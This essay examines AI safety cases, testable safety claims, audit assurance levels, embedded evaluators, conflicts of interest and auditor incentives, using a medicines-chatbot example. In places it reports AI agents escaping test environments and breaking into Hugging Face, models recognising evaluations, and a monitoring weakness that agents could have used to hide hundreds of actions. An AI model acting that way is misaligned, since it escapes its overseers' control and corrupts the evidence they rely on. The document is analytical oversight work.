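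A certifier of chatbots could make it easier to test how a new version compares with the old one. If she gives both versions the same few thousand questions and has pharmacists examine every answer that changed, she will either find that the update did harm or have grounds for being 99% sure that it did not.

### What a refutable claim must state

A developer who wants evidence to be able to count against its safety claim has to state:

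- which version of the system the claim covers, with which safeguards switched on
- what counts as a failure, who decides, and how many failures the graders are likely to miss
- which users and situations the claim covers, and how testers drew their sample
- the highest acceptable rate, the level of confidence, and any prior confidence that went into the calculation
- how many trials the testers planned, how many failures they allowed, and how many earlier attempts the developer made
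- how long the claim lasts, and which changes to the system or its users end it sooner.

For the medicines chatbot, the claim might be that version 4, with its dose filter on, recommends more than the maximum dose in a named reference book in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with British adults about their own medicines from March to May. Pharmacists, who miss at most a fifth of such cases, found none in 3,750 randomly chosen conversations on the developer's first attempt. If a hospital then finds 12 cases in 3,000 similar conversations in April, the claim is almost certainly false, and the developer cannot defend it by explaining what it meant by "safe".

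Deliberate misuse needs a separate claim, which states how much effort the system can withstand instead of how often it fails. A developer might say that five experienced attackers, with full access to the chatbot for 200 hours, failed to get instructions for poisoning someone undetected. If another team succeeded in 50 hours, that would show the chatbot is easier to misuse than the first result suggested.

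## Safety cases as arguments open to challenge

The claim about version 4 of the medicines chatbot covers overdoses, British adults and three months of use. A hospital that wants to offer the chatbot to patients also needs to know whether it recognises emergencies, how it responds when a parent asks about a child, and whether the testers overlooked a serious danger. No single test answers all these questions, so someone has to explain how the results together support a verdict. Engineers call this explanation a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

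The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Car makers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings now write them too.

### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is the conclusion the author wants readers to accept. The author divides it into sub-claims, and keeps dividing those until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results or inspection records. The claims at the bottom are called leaf claims.

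A safety case also needs a rule that explains why the lower claims justify the higher one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this rule the "argument" and describes it as the bridge between what people know or assume and the claim being examined. Safety case writers often leave it out because it seems obvious. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A critic can dispute the test results in such a case, but the case doesn't explain why good results would rule out every novel kind of attack.

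Assumptions are statements that the author relies on without proof. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. "The graders used last year's edition of the dosing reference book" is a useful defeater because anyone with access to the records can check it, whereas "The tests may be wrong" is too vague.

### A case for the medicines chatbot

Suppose the developer's top claim is that version 4, with its dose filter and age check on, is acceptably safe from March to May for British adults who ask about their own medicines. The developer supports this claim with four sub-claims.

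| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recommends more than the maximum dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. | Pharmacists found no cases in 3,750 conversations. | Users in spring will ask the same sorts of questions. |
| It fails to send people to urgent help in fewer than 1 in 100 emergencies. | It gave the right advice in all 300 test emergencies. | Real patients describe their symptoms as clearly as the testers did. |
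| It answers fewer than 1 in 100 questions about a child's dose. | The age check stopped all 300 test questions. | Parents reveal that they are asking about a child. |
| These are all the serious hazards. | Five pharmacists reviewed ten years of complaints about telephone advice lines. | A chatbot creates no serious hazard that a telephone line lacks. |

The rule that joins them is that a chatbot which stays within a justified limit for every serious hazard is acceptably safe.

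A pharmacist challenges the third row. The testers mentioned the child's age in all 300 questions, but a tired parent may type only "how much ibuprofen for a fever", and a parent the chatbot has turned away may ask again as if the medicine were for herself. The pharmacist accepts that the age check stopped every test question, but doubts that this result shows how the check will work with real parents. Philosophers call an objection that breaks the link between evidence and claim an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a hospital finding 12 overdoses in 3,000 conversations.

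To find out whether the pharmacist is right, the developer has her colleagues read 2,000 real conversations, with users' consent. They find 160 about children, of which the age check stopped 100. The chatbot answered the other 60, so it answers about 38% of questions about children instead of fewer than 1%. If it has 200,000 conversations a month, about 6,000 will be with parents whom the age check failed to stop. Testers found 8 dangerous answers in 1,000 with parents, and at that rate the chatbot would give about 48 dangerous answers a month about children's doses, so the original conclusion was wrong even though all the test results were correct.

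The developer could make the chatbot ask for the age and weight of whoever will take the medicine before it discusses any dose. This would create version 5, so the developer would have to repeat the overdose test or explain why the extra question could not affect the result. Alternatively, the developer could keep version 4 and argue that most of these parents would otherwise have guessed. This new argument would rest on a new assumption, which a survey of parents could test.

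### Four arguments for advanced AI

A general-purpose model has far more uses than the chatbot, and nobody can wait for the worst outcomes to happen before judging whether it is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to build a case for such systems. The developer first describes what it wants to deploy and where, lists the outcomes that must not happen, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that the model's weights are secure against theft. It then divides the deployment into smaller systems and argues that each is unlikely to cause a listed outcome, either alone or by interacting with the others. The top claim is that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

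Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could use into four categories.

In an **inability** argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. A red team, made up of testers who play the attacker, lists ways to cause one and designs proxy tasks that a system would have to master first. The developer must then show that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on them, that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, and that the system will stay incapable while it is in use. The red team must also be about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues think this may be hard to justify, because outsiders may build better software around the model than the red team did.

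In a **control** argument, the developer concedes that the system might be capable of serious harm, but argues that containment and monitoring would prevent it. The developer conservatively assumes that some models and users will try the best strategy they have for getting past the restrictions, so a red team has to look for such strategies.

**Trustworthiness.** The developer argues that the system consistently behaves as intended, even though it could cause great harm. The evidence comes from testing its behaviour in many circumstances. This evidence can mislead if users try harder to break the model than testers did, or if a rare, untested input causes a disaster. The developer also has to show that the model is not behaving well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expected that showing this would probably take fundamental advances in research. Evaluation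 awareness has since made the problem more pressing.

A **deference** argument holds that a system is safe because AI advisers judge it safe and those advisers are at least as reliable as human experts. The developer first needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers, and any weakness in it also weakens the deference argument.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as systems became more capable. This has already begun for cyberattacks. OpenAI has designated Astra Critical, so it cannot plausibly argue that the model is unable to carry out serious attacks, and its case for release has to depend on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. Clymer and colleagues also rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, for the confidence they could give and for how well they would work with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

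### From sketches to OpenAI's proposal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) set out the broader expectation that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. That year, the UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases. Its researchers built on Clymer and colleagues' categories to sketch an inability case for cyberattacks and a control case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies.

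Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think most work on AI safety cases starts too late. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards at every stage of design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In many AI safety cases, the argument starts with a finished model and rests on testers having found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want a case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would record, for example, whether the developer removed weapons research from the training data. This is good advice, because a developer who finds a dangerous capability in a finished model has already paid for the training and will be reluctant to start again.

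On 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly broken out of their test environments, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff manage a run, and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

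Some of OpenAI's guidelines would make good leaf claims. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tracking how often a model recognises tests and setting thresholds that would block the training run. An auditor could compare the recorded rate with the threshold. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Anyone with access could test this by sending a false alert and waiting.

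The guidelines cover only this stage of training and leave out deployment, the opposite of the gap that Feakins and colleagues found in earlier work. OpenAI has since gone further, reporting by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi judged that the training proposal would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice if it implemented the real version of everything in it, though he did not know whether that would be enough. His condition matters because a company can produce a document with all the right headings without changing how it trains a model.

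### When authors want the case to succeed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished the aircraft's safety case about two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws that probably caused the fire. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

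Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format itself encourages this. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. AI developers have an even stronger motive to find reassuring evidence, because a release may be worth billions of dollars. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similarly objected that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

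Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case grows out of evidence about risk collected throughout development. They call the kind Greenblatt fears "paper safety" and agree that AI developers could fall into it. They are right about good safety cases, but knowing the correct method is not enough, since the Nimrod safety case came from an industry with decades of experience.

A more direct remedy is to assign someone to argue against the safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That decision is weak evidence against Clymer and colleagues' proposal, which keeps the safety case and has a second party argue the other side.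 In the chatbot example, a pharmacist who had a reason to look for problems found what the developer had missed.

Appointing critics does not ensure that they review a safety case properly. QinetiQ was the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed in that role. A certifier can check its critics by planting, say, five errors in a copy of the case, such as a test result from the wrong version of the system, and counting how many they find. If they find only one, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound.

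Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. A single veto protects better than a majority vote, but all of these people work for the company that wants the model. The leaders responsible for a run would also have to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also tempt them to hide its faults. Performance reviews that rewarded staff for finding defeaters would reduce that temptation.

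Certifiers should also require a public record of defeaters, including unresolved ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such a record for a worked example that extends an earlier inability case from Google DeepMind. According to one entry, two claims depend on the same method of testing by proxy, so they give each other less independent support than they seem to. According to another, a step about human oversight was withdrawn for lack of evidence. Such admissions are a good sign because an author who only wanted to persuade would have left them out.

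The paper explains that an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument, and does not necessarily mean that the case fails. It adds that many of its defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument alone but matter less here, because the case also relies on control. This is reasonable as long as the control argument is sound. If that argument also has open defeaters, someone defending the case could use each argument to excuse the weaknesses of the other. A certifier should therefore check, for every open defeater, whether the top claim would still hold if the objection were correct.

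### Putting a number on confidence

Clymer and colleagues allow developers to assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. They found that advocates usually supported a method with an example where it gave a plausible answer, and they showed that the methods could also give implausible ones. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

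The chatbot's case shows some of the difficulties. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims. If they are independent, the probability that all four are true is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

If they all hold or all fail together, for instance because one badly chosen sample affects them all, the probability is 0.95. A regulator who accepts at most a 10% probability that the chatbot is unsafe would refuse it in the first case and approve it in the second, although the assessor's confidence in each row is the same in both cases.

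The result also depends on how the author draws the diagram, and this calculation gives careful authors lower confidence than careless ones. Dividing each sub-claim into two, with 95% confidence in each part, gives 0.95⁸, or about 66%, while forgetting the fourth row gives 0.95³, or about 86%.

A conservative assessor can avoid guessing whether the sub-claims are independent by adding up her doubts. If she has 5% doubt about each of four sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, however they are related, so she can be at least 80% confident that all four are true. But the total leaves out any doubt that nobody has thought of, and the 5% figures are still her own judgments.

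Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give numbers a smaller role. They first want the case to be "indefeasible", which roughly means that no remaining credible objection would change the decision. Its steps should rest on established theories, and people should have argued against the case. An assessor expresses her confidence in the whole case as a probability only after this, and combines it with test results by conservative Bayesian inference. If she is 95% confident that the engineering has left no faults, they say, a run of n hours without failure makes another 10n hours without failure likely. Without such confidence, the same run gives only about even odds of another n hours without failure.

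They also suggest claiming less at first. An aircraft maker might need confidence in a billion hours of flight over the life of a fleet, but only 100,000 hours in the first year, when few aircraft are flying. About 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to start, and each year's flight record would support the claim for the next year.

This approach is better than multiplying guesses, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems based on machine learning may not meet its requirements. The 95% must come from near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. They would therefore surround the AI with simpler parts that engineers can understand and verify. The chatbot's dose filter, which compares numbers with a table, is one such part. But engineers cannot use a table to recognise that "my chest feels funny" may describe an emergency,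 so the second row of the case still depends on the AI, and no engineering argument yet justifies 95% confidence in it.

### What critics can debate and what evidence can refute

Safety cases make a verdict much easier to debate. The pharmacist could find the weak assumption about parents because it was listed in the table; a certificate with only an average score would not have shown it. She could also argue that 1 missed emergency in 100 is far too many. Critics can't raise either objection if they are not allowed to read the case.

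Drawing up a safety case does not make a claim testable. In Feakins and colleagues' worked example, the top claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no probability or time period stated. Only a catastrophe could refute this directly. Clymer and colleagues' threshold of 0.1% is clearer, but nobody could run a thousand deployments to check it. In both cases, evidence available before a catastrophe can count against the top claim only by refuting a leaf claim or showing that a link in the argument is weak.

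The leaves vary widely. A model that completes a proxy task refutes the claim that it cannot. The claim that a red team is about as inventive as real attackers is harder to test, but a developer could hire a second team and compare their findings. If one team finds 20 ways to misuse a model, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, a method that ecologists use to count fish estimates the total as

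20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

Together the teams have found 23, so they have probably missed about two. If only 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60, and the teams have found 30 of them. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every strategy is equally easy to find. Obscure strategies are harder to find, so the true total is probably higher. An estimate of 30 missing strategies would already be a strong reason to reject the leaf claim.

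Deference arguments rest on the least testable claims. A developer can check AI advisers against human experts on questions whose answers are known, and a poor record would refute the claim that the advisers are reliable. A good record would be weaker evidence that they are reliable on the questions the developer needs them for, which human experts cannot answer. If the experts also cannot follow the advisers' reasons, they cannot debate the verdict.

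## Who checks the evidence and on what terms

To contest or repeat a finding, an outsider needs access, time, freedom to publish and independence from the company. The pharmacist who doubted the medicines chatbot's age check could show that she was right only because the developer let her colleagues read 2,000 real conversations. Without that access, she would have had just a plausible suspicion. With one afternoon to read, her colleagues might have found too few parents to be sure. A confidentiality agreement could have kept the result from patients, and a pharmacist who hoped to work for the developer might never have raised the matter.

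How much access an outside assessor needs depends on what she is checking. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's own claims or add independent methods. She needs only the conversations and the marking scheme to recount the pharmacists' grades, but she has to question the chatbot herself to learn how it responds to a parent who leaves out the child's age. Recounting takes less work, but it would have missed the fault in the age check.

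### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report often cannot tell how much the auditor had to trust the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. She might conclude that the version of the chatbot she received stayed within its limit. At AAL-2, she sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the whole company. She might also conclude that the developer sells the version it tested and acts on complaints. At AAL-3, she makes still fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems and procedures. She can rule out that the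 company has deceived her about something important only at AAL-4.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot audits to change that. An auditor who has to allow for deception must confirm independently that the company's logs are complete, that the model she tests is the one customers use, and that the company is not running a model it never mentioned.

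The amount of evidence is another obstacle, because auditors who cannot read most of it themselves are far from able to rule out deception. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. They spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers.

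The levels would let a hospital see when one favourable report on a chatbot deserves more trust than another. They grade the audit rather than the chatbot, so an AAL-2 auditor could conclude that a chatbot is dangerous, and an AAL-4 audit against a lax criterion would still provide little evidence of safety. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more auditing. But the proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, which is less obviously in the contributors' interest.

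### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1 that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It says at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four days, as NPR reports.

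Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio had access to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026.

The medicines chatbot shows how losing days of testing can weaken the evidence. If a team of pharmacists can grade 150 conversations a day, it can grade 600 in four days. If none of them contains a dangerous answer, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the rate of dangerous answers. In 20 days the team could grade 3,000 conversations and, again finding none, lower the limit to 0.1%. Nobody could certify a rate below 1 in 1,000 on four days' evidence, however well the chatbot did. Hiring more pharmacists would solve this problem, but it would help less with a test in which evaluators study the first results and then design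 harder tasks to follow up on surprises.

Delay hurts the developer and its customers too, but a developer usually knows about a release well in advance. It could give evaluators an earlier version to prepare with and keep the last few days for checking what has changed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. The SecureBio case supports his view, since AEF-1, a voluntary standard, asks for 20 days and SecureBio did not get even the five that OpenAI had agreed to. But AEF-1 also requires evaluators to describe their working conditions, so readers know how short the assessment was and can give it less weight.

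### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors work inside a company for weeks or months, where they can examine training and internal use as well as finished models. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such assessors "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro quotes the company as saying they also support its commitments under the White House Accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives the fullest account of the terms.

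| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, ending in two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a much broader survey |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
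| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Models' internal activity during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

These are substantial projects by competent organisations. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to test. For example, a single well-documented attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the claim that models have made none.

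Critics object that the assessors' access is nothing like an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a main purpose of an audit.

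OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of starting small, but it does not explain why the company promised more in September. OpenAI could also have drawn on the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and evaluators had signed two months earlier. It calls for evaluators to have the access that a company's senior staff would have when carrying out comparable risk assessments.

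The approved list is probably the most damaging restriction, and OpenAI could easily replace it. Suppose 5 of 100 researchers know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 30 people chosen at random has an 84% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company picks the 30, the chance could be zero, even if it picks them only because they have time to spare. Access to Slack is harder to arrange, because messages contain customers' data and colleagues' private remarks. Assessors could search the messages on the company's premises and ask permission to copy only what they need.

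### Permission to publish

An assessor who finds a fault has to be able to make it public. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Legal review for trade secrets is reasonable, but approval by the communications team is harder to defend because part of that team's job is to protect the company's reputation.

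METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter terms for a trial of embedded evaluation between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the evaluators could not then disclose independently. The company says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

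If the patches work, the exercise made OpenAI's systems safer. But it gave outsiders much less to debate, because they could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had removed a password or an embarrassing result.

Apollo's agreement is better in this respect. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least warns readers that evidence is missing.

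SecureBio's rule for prepublication review would suit most certifiers. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone make a weapon. Whenever it redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

### Jobs, investments and future access

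Anthropic announced the first embedded partnership in mid-September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators are to have employee-like access, which is more than OpenAI's assessors received. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict. The Forum's letter says that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, so the arrangement, as described, does not seem to meet that standard.

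Accenture could keep the two teams apart, and a large firm depends less on any one client than a small nonprofit does. But an earlier case gives some reason for doubt. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

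Evaluators that refuse payment can still feel pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR accepts free use of the companies' products but no other payment from them. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, has heard the same from other evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she quotes them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

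AEF-1 includes questions for evaluators about conflicts of interest, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds them too narrow. One question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, was discussing a job with the company, and the answer on the form was still "No". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

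Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The investment does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

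These gaps would be easy to close with questions about the past four years, pending job offers and competitors' stakes. The fear of losing access is harder to remove, because the developer would still decide whom to invite next time, whatever the form included.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses its auditor. Many factories in the state have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and under the usual system each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different arrangement.

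The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of factories. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for fine particles in smoke. The engineers' own measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

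Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their incentives therefore explain the difference better than their honesty or skill does. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

AI regulators could copy each reform, though some would be harder to apply.

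| Reform in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator draws the evaluator by lot from a qualified list | Very few organisations can test for some dangers |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a fund that pays the evaluators | Someone has to set the fee, and a low one buys a hasty audit |
| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats a random sample of the tests | The developer may have replaced the model by then |
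| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more when the second team confirms their results | For many safety questions, nobody knows the right answer |

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

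The experiment's lessons apply best to criteria like the medicines chatbot's limit of 1 in 1,000. As with the limit on smoke, a number separates passing from failing, and a second team can repeat the measurement if the developer keeps the tested version available. The lessons apply poorly to a criterion such as "acceptable risk". The engineers in Gujarat could expose a false reading because the limit and the method of measurement were fixed. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, a third opinion does not show that either was dishonest.

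Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories that broke the limit, so a truthful report had consequences. A truthful report on an AI system might change nothing if the law sets no limit and customers never read it.

### The dispute over licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments should set the outcomes they want from AI and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Governments would check the regulators' results and could withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that private regulators would compete to find better methods.

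Fathom's plan, part of which California enacted, is similar, except that developers opt in. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the plan separates facts about an AI system from political choices about how much risk to allow.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares both plans with the credit rating system before the 2008 crash. Banks paid government-certified agencies to rate packages of loans, and could take a package to another agency if the first refused it the top rating. Agencies that rated generously kept their customers, and the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave similarly, meeting the government's minimum and otherwise competing on speed and cost.

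Defenders of private auditing can reply that the threat of losing its licence would deter a verifier from bad work, which is true if the loss is likely enough. Suppose leniency earns a verifier an extra $3 million a year and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence in any year is above 3/20, or 15%. If only a catastrophe can expose a lenient verifier, the chance is likely to be far lower. Regular repeat tests by a second team could raise it above 15%, as long as the government acted on the results.

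Buyers of AI systems may not demand strict verification. Scholl notes that people who buy a building want strict fire rules because they do not want it to burn down. But a company that buys an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier, since strangers could bear much of the harm. Gujarat's factories were in the same position because their neighbours breathed the smoke.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from choosing the ones most likely to approve their systems. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing. That is true if every verifier has an equal chance of being chosen, but a regulator could give more assignments to verifiers whose earlier results had held up in repeat tests. Verifiers would then compete to be accurate rather than to please developers. This approach would suit measurable criteria, and California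 could consider it if it follows its November report's recommendation to license verifiers.

Scholl is right about a market in which developers choose their verifier and nobody repeats the tests. But his comparison does not show that private auditors must fail under other terms, and the Gujarat experiment is good evidence that the terms matter. A government laboratory would have problems too, since it would need the same scarce experts and could face political pressure to pass a national champion.

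### AIUC-1 and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) writes the AIUC-1 criteria, has AI agents tested against them, certifies those that pass and arranges insurance against the harm they cause. Outside firms such as Schellman can carry out audits, but AIUC has a commercial interest in how many agents meet its criteria.

Inspection and insurance have gone together before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association became the first TÜV, the same kind of inspection body as TÜV AUSTRIA.

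Insurance can correct the incentive that ruined credit ratings. A rating agency did not have to compensate investors whenever a top-rated loan failed, whereas an insurer that certifies a careless agent may have to pay for the damage. Insurance claims also help test the criteria. If certified agents cause as many losses as uncertified ones doing similar work, the criteria are probably not reducing losses.

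The correction works only for losses that the policy covers. If an agent causes $500 million of damage and the policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer bears 2% of the loss. The insurer has good reason to prevent the frequent small errors that produce most claims, such as wrong refunds, but much less reason to prevent a rare disaster. Harms that nobody can trace to the agent will not produce claims. For example, a patient who takes the wrong dose after using the medicines chatbot may never learn why she became ill.

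AIUC could also attract more customers by relaxing its criteria and raising its premiums to cover the extra claims. That might be profitable, and the certificate would look the same. Someone who does not depend on sales of certificates or insurance should therefore approve changes to the criteria, and AIUC should publish claims data with its reasons for each change.

### Whether two auditors would agree

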